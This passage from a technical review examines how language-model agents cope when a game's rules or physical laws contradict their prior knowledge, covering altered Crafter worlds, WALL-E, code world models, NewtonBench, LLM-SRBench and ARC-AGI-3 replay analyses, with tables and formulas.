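ReAct lost almost nothing when only the layout changed. Its low rewards in the other worlds may come from its prior, but new rules can also make a game harder for any agent. DreamerV3 provides a rough control. In the world with altered survival and task-dependency rules, it kept 83% of its ordinary reward when it trained there from scratch, while ReAct kept 19%. When DreamerV3 instead trained in ordinary Crafter and moved to this world without further training, its reward fell to 2.2. This world therefore seems hard mainly for agents that expect the ordinary rules. In the world with all three changes, DreamerV3 did poorly even after training there, so some of that world's difficulty has other causes. The comparison is imperfect because DreamerV3 trained for a million steps, which is enough time to discover rules by chance that an agent with five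 episodes would miss.

### Expectations against observations

The last section suggested warning a model that its rules may be out of date. The prompts in Mars include such a warning, that some mechanics differ from Minecraft, but it helped GPT-4 too little. After five episodes, at most 68% of the rules that IfR had written were correct and they covered at most 28% of the true rules, as graded by GPT-4. Terrain rules were the easiest to find and task-dependency rules the hardest.

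The prior also affects which data the agent collects. In the task-dependency world, the agent can collect coal from a diamond block with its bare hands. GPT-4's prior was that this block requires an iron pickaxe, so the agent did not try without one and never saw the coal. The board-game data came from players who moved at random, so the model's prior did not affect it. An agent that chooses its own actions can keep a wrong rule indefinitely if it avoids every action that would test the rule.

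The other reason is that GPT-4 seems to have filled in what normally happens instead of reading what did happen. In one case the agent mined a diamond by accident, received coal, and then wrote down the rule that interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond. With the tiebreak, the model might have trusted the written rules over the recordings, but that doesn't explain the diamond rule, because none of the example rules in the prompt concerned diamonds. Another method in the study, the Skill Library, stored plans that had worked and made a similar mistake. An agent that had apparently mined grass by accident and received wood saved the plan "mine the tree block to get wood", because the attempt had succeeded.

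Having the correct rules in context was not enough either. In one run GPT-4 wrote that a table requires two diamonds, but its next plan was to gather wood for it. When Tang and colleagues put the true rules of the survival and task-dependency world in the prompt, ReAct's reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9, still well below its 7.7 in the ordinary game. When they put the ordinary rules in the prompt for the task-dependency world, its reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8.

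The board-game models, by contrast, turned complete rules into correct programs almost every time. Part of the difference may be that a program applies a rule every time a planner runs it, whereas a model given the rule in a prompt can revert to its usual expectation at each decision.

### Overriding the prediction

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, used code in this way without writing a full code world model. The language model itself predicts what will happen, and a few short Python functions correct it. The method works as follows:

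1. The agent proposes an action. The language model predicts whether it will succeed and then fills in the resulting state.
2. The agent plays, and a program compares the predictions with the real outcomes. It collects the wrong ones, counting only mistakes about success or failure.
3. The language model reads the recorded transitions and writes rules in English that explain them. One such rule is that mining fails if the tool does not suit the material. The model also revises or drops older rules that conflict with the transitions.
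4. The language model rewrites each rule as a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns success or failure, together with an explanation and a suggestion.
5. A program deletes every function that mispredicts a recorded transition and prunes the others to a small set.
6. From then on, when a function that applies disagrees with the language model's prediction, the function's answer replaces it. The agent reads the explanation and can choose another action.

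The pruning in step 5 is a covering problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program keeps rule i, let yⱼ be 1 if the kept rules correct wrong prediction j, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if rule i corrects that prediction. The program looks for the choice that maximises

Σ yⱼ − λ Σ xᵢ, where yⱼ ≤ Σ aᵢⱼ xᵢ for every j

The condition means that a wrong prediction counts as corrected only if some kept rule corrects it. Each kept rule adds a very small penalty λ, so the program keeps a rule if it corrects even one mistake that no other kept rule corrects. Suppose rule A corrects mistakes 1 to 4, rule B corrects 3 and 4, and rule C corrects 5. The program keeps A and C and drops B. It also drops rules that only confirm what the language model already predicted correctly, so the final set shows where the prior, or the model's use of it, was wrong.

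Zhou and colleagues claim that, because language models already have so much prior knowledge, "only a few additional rules suffice". Their first tests support this. WALL-E beat the success rates of earlier agents in Minecraft by 15–30%, and it completed 95% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. But both tests used the environments' usual rules. The mining rule in step 3 is a Minecraft convention, so the code there reinforced something that was probably already part of the model's prior knowledge.

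### WALL-E 2.0 in the altered worlds

Six months later, *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Mars. The new version adds a knowledge graph, which records what each item requires or consumes, and a scene graph, which records where the agent has seen things. The agent used GPT-4, learned for five episodes and took 5,600 steps in the game. The baselines included ReAct, the Skill Library, IfR, the first WALL-E, and Reflexion, which adds self-criticism to ReAct.

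The paper reports an average reward of 6.7 over the seven altered worlds, compared with 5.5 for IfR and 5.1 for the first WALL-E. Splitting the worlds by whether the rules for mining and building changed gives a different picture:

| Method | Ordinary Crafter | Three worlds with the usual mining and building rules | Four worlds with altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
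| Skill Library | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| ReAct | 7.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| IfR | 9.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| WALL-E | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| WALL-E 2.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| DreamerV3, trained in each world | 11.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |

WALL-E 2.0 led IfR by 2.5 points in worlds where the usual mining and building rules held, but by only 0.2 in worlds where they did not. With nine trials per world, the smaller lead is far too small to be meaningful. The first WALL-E did no better in those worlds than ReAct, which keeps no record of rules. With all three groups of rules altered, WALL-E 2.0 scored 1.3.

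Zhou and colleagues also report Crafter's standard score, which gives extra weight to rare achievements:

S = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Raising one achievement from 0% to 10% increases 1 + S by about 12%, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only about 0.5%. WALL-E 2.0 averaged 15.3% in the altered worlds, about twice as much as IfR, but nearly half of its total came from the survival world. It scored 50.8% there, more than double its result in the ordinary game. The zombies in that world are harmless and edible, which may have helped. The world is not easier for every agent, though, since DreamerV3 did somewhat worse there than in ordinary Crafter.

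The ablation experiments are more informative about code. An agent without a world model earned an average reward of 3.6. Checking its actions with an uncorrected language model raised this only to 3.8, presumably because the agent and the model made the same wrong assumptions. Adding the learned rules to the world model raised the reward to 6.7, while adding them only to the agent's prompt raised it to 5.5. The 5.5 is identical to IfR's reward, so it may come from the same runs. If so, the two versions differ in more than where the rules are applied. Without pruning, the reward was 1.5, much lower than with no rules. A wrong rule in code does more damage than a wrong guess by the model because the rule applies whenever its conditions hold.

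These results come from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Newer models may explore more boldly or interpret surprising outcomes more carefully, so the size of the gap is probably a poor guide to current systems.

### When the prior is mostly wrong

The published settings for Mars have 19 entries for what a player can collect, place and make, and 14 of them differ from ordinary Crafter in the task-dependency world. With no limit on the number of code rules, WALL-E 2.0 ended with six. Its reward rose with each increase that Zhou and colleagues tried, from 4.3 with one rule to 5.7 with three, 6.2 with five and 6.7 with six. Six rules could be enough to cover these 14 changes, because one general rule that looks up requirements in the knowledge graph can cover several entries, but the reward figures don't suggest that a handful is enough.

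The method also misses an important kind of mistake because it compares only whether actions succeed or fail. It assumes that the rest of the next state follows from that result, so an agent that builds a table has one more table and fewer materials. This works when the language model knows the recipe. In the task-dependency world, the model may correctly predict that mining stone will succeed but expect it to yield a stone when it actually yields a diamond. If success means only that the action worked, the comparison counts this prediction as correct, and no rule will fix it. The knowledge graph can store the true yield, which may be why the reward was 6.7 with both code rules and graphs but 5.1 with code rules alone. The paper reports that the learned rules eventually corrected 92.3% of the language model's wrong predictions, but this figure also covers only success and failure.

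Zhou and colleagues print nine rules that the system learned in Mars, and none contains a reversal like those in the first table. Most are ordinary Crafter rules. For example, making a tool requires a nearby table. Zhou and colleagues do not say which worlds the rules come from. One of the nine, that mining stone requires at least a wooden pickaxe, is false in all four worlds with altered task dependencies.

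Some of the printed functions also reintroduce the language model's prior assumptions. The function for mining iron accepts a diamond pickaxe, a tool that exists in Minecraft but not in Mars. Two others query the language model while they run. One of them queries it about which materials a tool requires, so the answer comes from the same expectations that the code is supposed to correct. The prompts encourage this because they instruct the model to use its knowledge of the environment and to avoid rules about specific items, although most of the altered rules in Mars are about specific items.

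Another rule changed meaning when it was translated from English into Python. The English version requires the player to have the materials for whatever they place, but the Python function checks the inventory for the finished item. In Mars, a player builds a table on the spot and never carries one, so this function would predict that placing a table always fails. Under the paper's procedure, it could have passed only if the recordings used to check it contained no successful table placement.

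Randomness is also a problem, because the method deletes a rule after a single wrong prediction. A rule that holds nine times out of ten has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of remaining after 20 transitions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot represent such rules. For instance, gathering resources at night in Mars often fails because of hostile creatures but sometimes works.

### Patching or writing the whole program

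The argument for patching is that the agent can start playing at once and learn from little data, because the language model supplies everything that has not been corrected. Zhou and colleagues argue that a complete set of rules for an environment as complex as Mars would be too large to write, and that methods such as WorldCoder would not scale to it. They did not test this, because none of their baselines writes a complete program.

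Correcting a language model's expectations with code is a good choice when those expectations are mostly right. But the expectations that the code doesn't correct stay inside the model, where nobody can read them, and each prediction requires another slow call to the model. In Mars, WALL-E 2.0 checked only one action ahead, which is enough to reject an impossible action but not to work out that two stones lead to two diamonds and then to a table.

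A language model asked to write Crafter as a complete program would probably start from the same expectations and write the ordinary recipes. But each recipe would then be a line of code, and a replay check that compares the whole inventory would fail as soon as a stone turned into a diamond. Fixing 14 of 19 entries would be tedious but not complicated. As with a patch, a recipe that the agent never tried would stay uncorrected. The program would also have to cover everything that WALL-E leaves to the language model, from the movement of zombies to the effects of hunger.

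Two projects from 2025 write complete programs for games of this kind, though their results do not settle the question. *PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs into one world model and tests it on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It also tests altered versions of both games, which rearrange the types of objects seen in a short demonstration. As described, this changes the layout but not the dynamics. The agent was the only one in the comparison to earn a positive reward in either version of Montezuma's Revenge, which requires collecting a key, even though the demonstration earned no reward. This is good evidence that the program learned rules instead of memorising one room, but because a key does the same thing in both rooms, it is not evidence that the method can replace a wrong expectation.

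*One Life to Learn* (2025) uses Crafter itself and addresses randomness. Its environment, Crafter-OO, provides the full game state as structured data and keeps the original actions. The paper describes it as a reimplementation of Crafter, so neither the rules nor the layout is meant to contradict what a language model knows about the game. Success there would show that a learner can model a large game with random events, but the learner would still benefit from the language model's prior knowledge. Running a similar method on the task-dependency world of Mars, with WALL-E 2.0 as the baseline, would compare the two approaches directly.

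## Physical laws that differ from the textbook

In the altered Crafter worlds, a wrong rule usually predicts the wrong item, so one observation can reveal the error. A wrong physical law may give numbers that are only slightly off, and adjusting a constant can reduce the error without correcting the law. Language models also have strong priors about physics, because textbooks print the same equations and simulation code repeats the same default values.

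### How a textbook law appears in code

A physical prior can supply the equation, its constants and the integrator, which is the procedure that computes the next position and velocity from the current ones. All of these appear in the CartPole program that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Dainese and colleagues (shortened here, with simpler names):

```python
gravity, tau = 9.8, 0.02
temp = (force + pole_mass * half_length * pole_speed**2 * sin(angle)) / total_mass
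pole_acc = (gravity * sin(angle) - cos(angle) * temp) / (
    half_length * (4/3 - pole_mass * cos(angle)**2 / total_mass))
# another line computes cart_acc from pole_acc
cart_position += tau * cart_speed
cart_speed += tau * cart_acc
```

The lines for `temp` and `pole_acc` are the standard equation of motion for a pole on a cart. The environment's description contains no equation, yet Llama 3 wrote the same one. The last two lines use Euler's method, which multiplies each rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the current value.

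The order of those two lines is also a convention. Here the position changes first, using the old speed, while many simulators update the speed first and use the new one. A push on a resting cart with an upright pole accelerates it at about 9.8, so the two versions would place the cart about 0.004 apart after one step (0.02² × 9.8). A strict replay check would reject one of them, even though the law and every constant are right.

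### Discrete tasks and continuous control

In 2024, Dainese and colleagues tested code world models in 18 environments. Six have discrete actions, such as a push to the left or right, and twelve have continuous ones, such as how hard to turn each joint of a robot. The programs written by GPT-4 Turbo had an average accuracy of 0.91 on the discrete tasks and 0.40 on the continuous ones. The planner's average return was 0.81 on the discrete tasks and 0.26 on the continuous ones, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true environment. The same gap appeared with Llama 3.

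The type of action is not the whole explanation, since three of the six discrete tasks are also physics problems. Some individual results with GPT-4 Turbo are more informative than the averages:

| Task | Actions | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | Discrete | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | Discrete | 0.53 | Not available |
| InvertedPendulum: balance a pole on a cart | Continuous | 0.66 | 0.08 |
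| Pendulum: swing up a single rod | Continuous | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Reacher: move a jointed arm to a target | Continuous | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Ant: make a four-legged robot walk | Continuous | 0.33 | 0.69 |

CartPole and InvertedPendulum pose nearly the same problem, and the textbook equation applies to both. But InvertedPendulum runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that the generated programs could not call. The program for InvertedPendulum scored 0.66, which could mean that it got every next state wrong, since next states count for only a third of the score. If so, the score does not reveal whether the program has the wrong law, the wrong constants or a different integrator, because even a tiny error makes a state count as wrong.

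The Ant program has no law of motion. It produces the next state by adding random noise to the current one, a step labeled in a comment as a simplified transition. The planner still earned an average reward of 897 with it, compared with −33 for random play and 1,305 for planning in the true environment. The program's reward function probably explains this. The robot's movements affect only a penalty for effort in that function, so the best plan is to move as little as possible, and a robot that stands still keeps collecting a bonus for not falling over. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that a program has the physics right.

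The language models that wrote these programs are now old. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the generated code call a physics simulator, so the language model would not have to write the contacts and joints itself. Their results show where textbook knowledge was not enough, but they don't cover cases where it is false, because none of their environments has altered physics.

### Wrong law or wrong constants

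Suppose the force between two objects falls off as 1/r^1.5, where r is the distance between them, but the language model writes the familiar inverse-square law, 1/r². Both laws give a force of 1 at r = 1. At greater distances, the inverse-square force is too low by a factor of √r. Multiplying it by a fitted constant k can hide part of this error. Between r = 1 and r = 1.2, setting k = 1.046 makes the largest percentage error as small as possible.

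| r | True force | Imported rule | Error | Error with k fitted to r = 1 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | +4.6% |
| 1.2 | 0.761 | 0.694 | −9% | −4.6% |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.250 | −29% | −26% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | −50% | −48% |

If all the recordings come from distances between 1 and 1.2, and the check tolerates errors of 5%, the wrong law passes. At r = 4 it still gives only about half the true force. How well a constant can hide this particular error depends on q, the largest recorded distance divided by the smallest. The smallest achievable maximum error is

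(√q − 1) / (√q + 1)

which is 4.6% for q = 1.2, 17% for q = 2 and 33% for q = 4.

Logarithms separate the law from the constant. For a force k/rⁿ,

log F = log k − n · log r

so on a graph of log F against log r, the exponent n sets the slope and k sets the height. A program with the right law and a badly fitted constant is off by the same percentage at every distance, and one accurate measurement is enough to correct it. Finding the wrong exponent takes at least two distances, and they need to be far enough apart. If each measurement can be off by 5%, forces at r = 1 and r = 1.2 leave n anywhere between about 0.95 and 2.05, which includes the textbook value. Forces at r = 1 and r = 4 narrow it to between 1.43 and 1.57. As with the missing tiebreak in army5x5a, more recordings of the usual kind may not help, but a few from the right place will.

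### Altering the laws on purpose

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, tested whether language models can find laws that contradict the textbook. They started from known laws in 12 areas of physics and changed their operators and exponents, one step at a time. For gravity, one such series is:

- Textbook: F = G · m₁m₂ / r²
- Easy: F = G′ · m₁m₂ / r^1.5
- Medium: F = G′ · (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5
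- Hard: F = G′ · (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5

Each area has three such series, which makes 108 altered laws. No change adds a variable, and no later change simply undoes an earlier one. Zheng and colleagues state that all the altered laws are dimensionally coherent, meaning that their units fit together, but this is doubtful for some of the harder ones. In heat conduction, for example, some laws add an area to a temperature difference, and no constant in front of the sum can make those units match. The harder laws can therefore break expectations about physical laws in general, as well as about one particular equation.

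The agent discovers the law by experiment:

1. The prompt lists the variables and warns that the laws of this universe may differ from our own.
2. The agent chooses values for the variables, up to 20 sets at a time, and receives the results. It has up to ten rounds.
3. In the simplest setting, the result is the output of the law itself. In the other two, known equations stand between the law and the measurement. To find the law for the speed of sound, for instance, the agent sets the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, and sees only how long an echo takes to return.
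4. The agent submits the law as a Python function.

The main score, symbolic accuracy, is the share of answers with the correct form. A language model compares each answer with the true law and ignores the values of physical constants, so a right law with a badly fitted constant counts as correct. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. A second score measures the numerical error:

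RMSLE = √( (1/N) × Σ [ln(ŷᵢ + 1) − ln(yᵢ + 1)]² )

where yᵢ is the true value and ŷᵢ the predicted one. For large values, a prediction twice too high adds an error of about 0.69. For values far below 1, the added 1 swamps the difference. With two unit masses at r = 4, the altered gravity law gives a force of about 0.000008 and the inverse-square law half of that, so the formula registers almost no error. On the Bose–Einstein distribution, a law of statistical physics, GPT-5 had the right form in only 25% to 67% of runs, depending on the setting, but its numerical error rounded to zero throughout. A low error on this measure does not mean that the model found the law.

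### Results by difficulty

Of the 11 language models in the study, GPT-5 had the highest symbolic accuracy, 72.9% over all tasks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.0%. The three models that do not reason at length before answering, including GPT-4.1, all stayed below 10%. These figures are for agents without a code interpreter. The breakdown for the two leading models when they did have one is, in percent:

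| Setting | GPT-5, easy | Medium | Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 92.4 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 95.8 | 88.9 | 61.1 |
| Simple system | 90.3 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 88.2 | 68.1 | 39.6 |
| Complex system | 71.5 | 43.1 | 31.2 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 16.0 |

Strong models could thus replace a textbook law with the altered one when the change was small and they measured the law's output directly. They did better than GPT-4 did in the altered Crafter worlds, though the tasks and models are very different. Accuracy fell as the law became more complicated, and fell further when the data depended on the law only through other equations.

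The main experiments include no runs with the unaltered laws, so it is hard to say how much of the failure comes from the prior. The results by area don't suggest that famous laws are especially hard to replace. Average accuracy was 48.6% for gravitation, the third-highest of the 12 areas, and 18.1% for the Bose–Einstein distribution, which Zheng and colleagues call the most obscure. This is only weak evidence against a strong prior being the main obstacle, because the areas also differ in mathematical difficulty.

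When Zheng and colleagues added noise to the measurements at a level of just 0.0001, GPT-5 mini's symbolic accuracy fell by 13–15%. With more noise, accuracy kept falling while the numerical error stayed fairly stable. The model was apparently settling on wrong laws that fitted the data well.

### What a code interpreter changed

Access to a Python interpreter helped the weaker models substantially and slightly hurt the stronger ones. GPT-5 fell from 72.9% to 69.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65.0% to 62.0%. Both effects were extreme for the speed of sound. GPT-4.1 mini went from 0 to 12 correct answers in 12 runs on the medium laws, measured directly, while GPT-5 went from 11 to 4 in 12 runs on the hard laws in the complex system.

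One published run shows why calculation helps. GPT-4.1, without the interpreter, investigated the easy gravity law from the worked example. It measured the force between two masses of 2 at distances of 4, 8, 16 and 32. From r = 4 to r = 8, the force fell by a factor of 2.83, which is 2^1.5, whereas an inverse-square law would give a factor of 4. The model still submitted an inverse-square law, with a constant that is correct at r = 1. At r = 4, this law gives half the force the model had measured. The model had enough data to reject the law but did not work out what the measurements implied.

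With the interpreter, the same model divided the measured forces by the inverse-square predictions and got ratios such as 1.41, 3.16 and 31.6. It then tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found that 1.5 fitted best. The model still assumed that the force depends on the product of the masses, as in the textbook. That assumption was correct here but would have failed on the hard law, where the force depends on their sum.

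By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the interpreter on the law for heat transfer, which is Q = mcΔT in textbooks. The altered law raises c, the specific heat, to the power 2.5. Without the interpreter, the model compared two values of c, took logarithms and found the exponent. With it, the model tested the textbook law and a few variants with whole-number exponents, all of which failed. It wrote that none of the ratios was constant, then submitted "the most common heat transfer law" anyway. Its own output had shown a ratio of about 1,015 at c = 100, close to the 1,000 that the missing factor of c^1.5 would produce. The model returned to the textbook law because it had run out of alternatives and had to submit something, much as GPT-5.2 returned to the colour rule in the Box Task.

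Zheng and colleagues attribute the stronger models' losses to settling too early for an acceptable fit. GPT-5 mini used 69% of its code for fitting functions, while GPT-4.1 used 28% for that and 45% for arithmetic. Agents with the interpreter also ran fewer experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 24 sets of inputs to 15, and GPT-5's from 30 to 25, out of a possible 200. The weaker models also ran fewer experiments but still improved, so collecting less data is not harmful by itself. Zheng and colleagues call their evidence for early settling suggestive, and they selected the individual runs above as illustrations.

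### Disguised equations and added terms

A language model can appear to discover a law that it has only memorized. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to prevent this. For 111 problems, it rearranges equations from Feynman's physics lectures to solve for a different variable, so that a formula for an oscillator's energy becomes a formula for its mass. The physics stays the same, but the equation looks unfamiliar. Another 128 problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might contain the usual −kA², where A is a concentration, and an unusual kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

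The language model receives a fixed set of data and cannot run experiments. The table compares GPT-4o mini without data with the same model inside LLM-SR, a method that evolves equations written as Python functions. An answer counts as accurate if it is within 10% of the true value at every test point.

| Problems | No data: right form | LLM-SR: right form | LLM-SR: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised equations | 7% | 32% | 40% |
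| Added terms, chemistry | 0% | 11% | 53% |
| Added terms, biology | 0% | 17% | 29% |
| Added terms, physics | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| Added terms, materials | 0% | 20% | 88% |

Disguised equations were easier, presumably because the model could still use what it knew about them. (The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on problems with added terms, but this matches materials science alone. Weighted over all four fields, the best combination of method and model reaches about 13.5%.)

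The materials problems are a clear case of wrong laws with well-fitted constants. LLM-SR's equations were accurate for 88% of them but had the right form for only 20%, so on at least two thirds of the problems, an equation of the wrong form passed a fairly strict numerical test. When Shojaee and colleagues tested values outside the range of the data, every method's errors grew, but methods that found the right form more often tended to extrapolate better.

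All three language models in that study were small and are now dated. Zheng and colleagues later gave the disguised equations to newer models without any data, and GPT-4.1 solved 35% of them, more than the best method in the original study solved with data and 1,000 calls per problem. Solving a familiar equation for another variable no longer hides it well. On NewtonBench, every model scored zero without data, as expected, because the benchmark deliberately alters the laws so that the remembered answer is wrong.

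### One equation or a whole simulator

Of these studies, only the one by Dainese and colleagues requires a full simulator. NewtonBench and LLM-SRBench require one equation, whose variables are given in advance. To write a code world model, a language model must also decide which quantities matter, how the forces combine, what happens on contact and when an episode ends. A model that cannot find a single altered law is unlikely to do better at writing a full simulator, so failures on these benchmarks are more likely than successes to carry over to code world models.

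A simulator can also make a wrong law harder to notice. In the worked example, suppose an object of mass 1 starts at rest at r = 1.2 and the time step is 0.02. The inverse-square law gets the force wrong by 0.066, so the object's speed is off by only 0.0013 after one step. A replay check that tests single steps and tolerates errors of 0.01 would accept this, but after 20 steps the error in speed is about 0.027. Planners simulate many steps ahead (100 in the continuous tasks of Dainese and colleagues), so checking longer stretches of recorded motion would better test whether a law is accurate enough for planning. However, a planner that stays within the recorded range may do well with a wrong law whose constants fit, and symbolic accuracy does not reflect that.

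Other benchmarks address some of the gaps. *PhysGym* varies how much prior knowledge the agent receives, which should help separate the effect of the prior from the difficulty of the problem. *Gravity-Bench-v1* places agents in simulated gravitational systems, some with physics unlike the real world's, and limits how many observations they can make. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes the control that NewtonBench lacks, a scene with ordinary physics and three movable balls in a room. Each of 14 other scenes changes one law.

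*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) runs all 324 NewtonBench tasks with Gemini models and Muse-Glimmer-30B. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that current models often generate better laws than the ones they select. Better checking could fix this problem without any change to the prior. In the heat-transfer run, by contrast, the right law was never among the candidates.

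Of the newer benchmarks, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) is the closest to a code world model. It argues that earlier interactive tests mostly shift the parameters of known laws and reveal which variables matter. Its agents place test particles in simulated worlds with unusual force laws, take noisy measurements of the particles' motion, and revise their hypotheses. Part of the score measures how well the resulting law predicts the paths of unseen particles. An inverse-square law fitted to a narrow range of distances would probably predict these paths badly once a particle left that range.

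## ARC-AGI-3: games built without cultural references

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation made by hand and released in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The games have no familiar names, unlike NewtonBench, which changes the laws of physics but keeps the variable names, and the altered Crafter worlds, which still contain trees, cows and diamonds.

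ARC-AGI-3 doesn't name the objects in its games, so a language model has to decide for itself what the coloured shapes resemble, and it may compare them with the wrong game. This tests the model's prior assumptions differently from altered Crafter, a game with reversed rules in which the word "diamond" led GPT-4 to a particular false rule.

### The games and the score

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games limited to "core knowledge" that it treats as innate in people: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers exclude numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". A game's name could also give away its rules, so the foundation publicly identifies games only by four-character codes such as ls20.

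Each frame has 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between the player's actions. Every game has at least six levels and several mechanics. The first level is a tutorial that random play sometimes completes. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, and the designers require that a million random steps complete none of these later levels.

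The designers also tried to avoid games that resemble each other or existing video games. In their practical test, two games are too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. As described, the test compares the foundation's games only with each other, so a game could pass and still look like Breakout to a language model.

Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the main rules, which lead to this formula for one game:

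score = Σ i · min(1, hᵢ / aᵢ)² / Σ i

Here hᵢ is the human baseline for level i and aᵢ is the number of actions the AI took. An unsolved level counts as zero. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level, and beating the baseline earns nothing extra. The Decoder reports only that later levels count more, but published scores are consistent with weighting each level by its number. In a six-level game, the first level would then be worth 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.76%, a figure that recurs in published tables.

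The human baseline seems to have changed. At launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, but the foundation's September 2026 account uses the median player who completed the level. A median is easier to match, and scoring enlarges the effect by squaring the ratio of human to AI actions. If the median player needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, an AI slower than both gets 2.25 times the credit for the same play. Scores from different months are only roughly comparable, though the change can't explain the size of the gains since launch, when the best model scored 0.37%.

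### The wrong games

In spring 2026 the foundation examined 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 playing the public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with it. The staff then looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand.

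The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these actions into the winning strategy, which is to rotate the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern.

In another type of failure, the models mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout, Pong, Boulder Dash and Powder Toy, a simulation of falling particles. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for sand physics or for Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading a colour across a board. It also mistook ls20, which involves combinations of keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear bricks, and scored 0% on that game. According to ARC Prize, the model developed a theory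 of the whole game from a local resemblance, then used its actions to test that theory.

The third type of failure came after a success. On ka59, Opus 4.7 believed that a click teleported its character, and the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required it to match shapes and push things, but the model revised its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. Its score of 2.04% fits the formula above. The first of seven levels is worth at most 1/28, or 3.57%, so the model earned more than half of that level's credit with a wrong theory. The shortfall implies a human baseline of about 28 actions.

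| Game | What it requires | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cd82 | Turn a container, then dip it to copy a target | Sand physics, Flood-It | Saw both effects, made no plan from them |
| ar25 | Use mirrored movement, later a movable axis | Named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi | Solved level 1 correctly, then invented rules about punching holes and flipping |
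| ka59 | Match shapes and push | Saw the two targets and the second character, did not commit to a plan | Clicking teleports, later clicking fills a target |
| cn04 | Rotate a shape, then place it | Not discussed | Found this at step 23, then pursued overlapping shapes and a false sign of progress |

These examples show that language models can supply cultural references even when a game has none. They don't show how much the wrong comparisons hurt performance, because the analysis includes no count of how often each failure occurred or how often a model compared a game with another and still played well. A model may also mention Tetris because it is already stuck, in which case the comparison is a symptom of the failure.

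### Committing too early or not at all

ARC Prize sums up the difference between the models as "wrong compression" for Opus 4.7 and "failure to compress" for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 quickly reduced its observations to a single theory and acted on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but rarely turned a theory into a plan.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Opus 4.7 behaved as if it had assigned nearly all the probability to one theory, while GPT-5.5 behaved as if it never narrowed its theories down. A model like Opus 4.7 needs evidence that contradicts its theory and a reason to take that evidence seriously. A model like GPT-5.5 would benefit more from choosing an action for which its remaining theories predict different results. On ar25, for instance, a single key press near the suspected mirror line could have distinguished reflection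 from anything resembling Tetris.

The contrast between the models is less certain than it sounds, because their reasoning came from different setups. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so the foundation ran it in an "analysis mode" that asks for more explicit descriptions of how it interprets the game. That prompt may have lengthened its list of interpretations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the official test setup discarded a later OpenAI model's reasoning after each action, and that one point of dispute was whether the setup used an older interface without features that Anthropic's already offered. If GPT-5.5 also lost its reasoning after every action, it had to work out its theory again each time, which would look much like an inability to commit to one.

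The theories in these replays were also plain text. The models did not have to state them as rules that give definite predictions, and no program compared them with the recorded frames. Writing the theories as code and checking them against the replays could plausibly help with two of the three failures. A program for ka59 in which a click teleports the character would have failed the check at the first frame it mispredicted. A program that simulates Breakout would probably fail within the first few frames of ls20.

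### A Python model for every game

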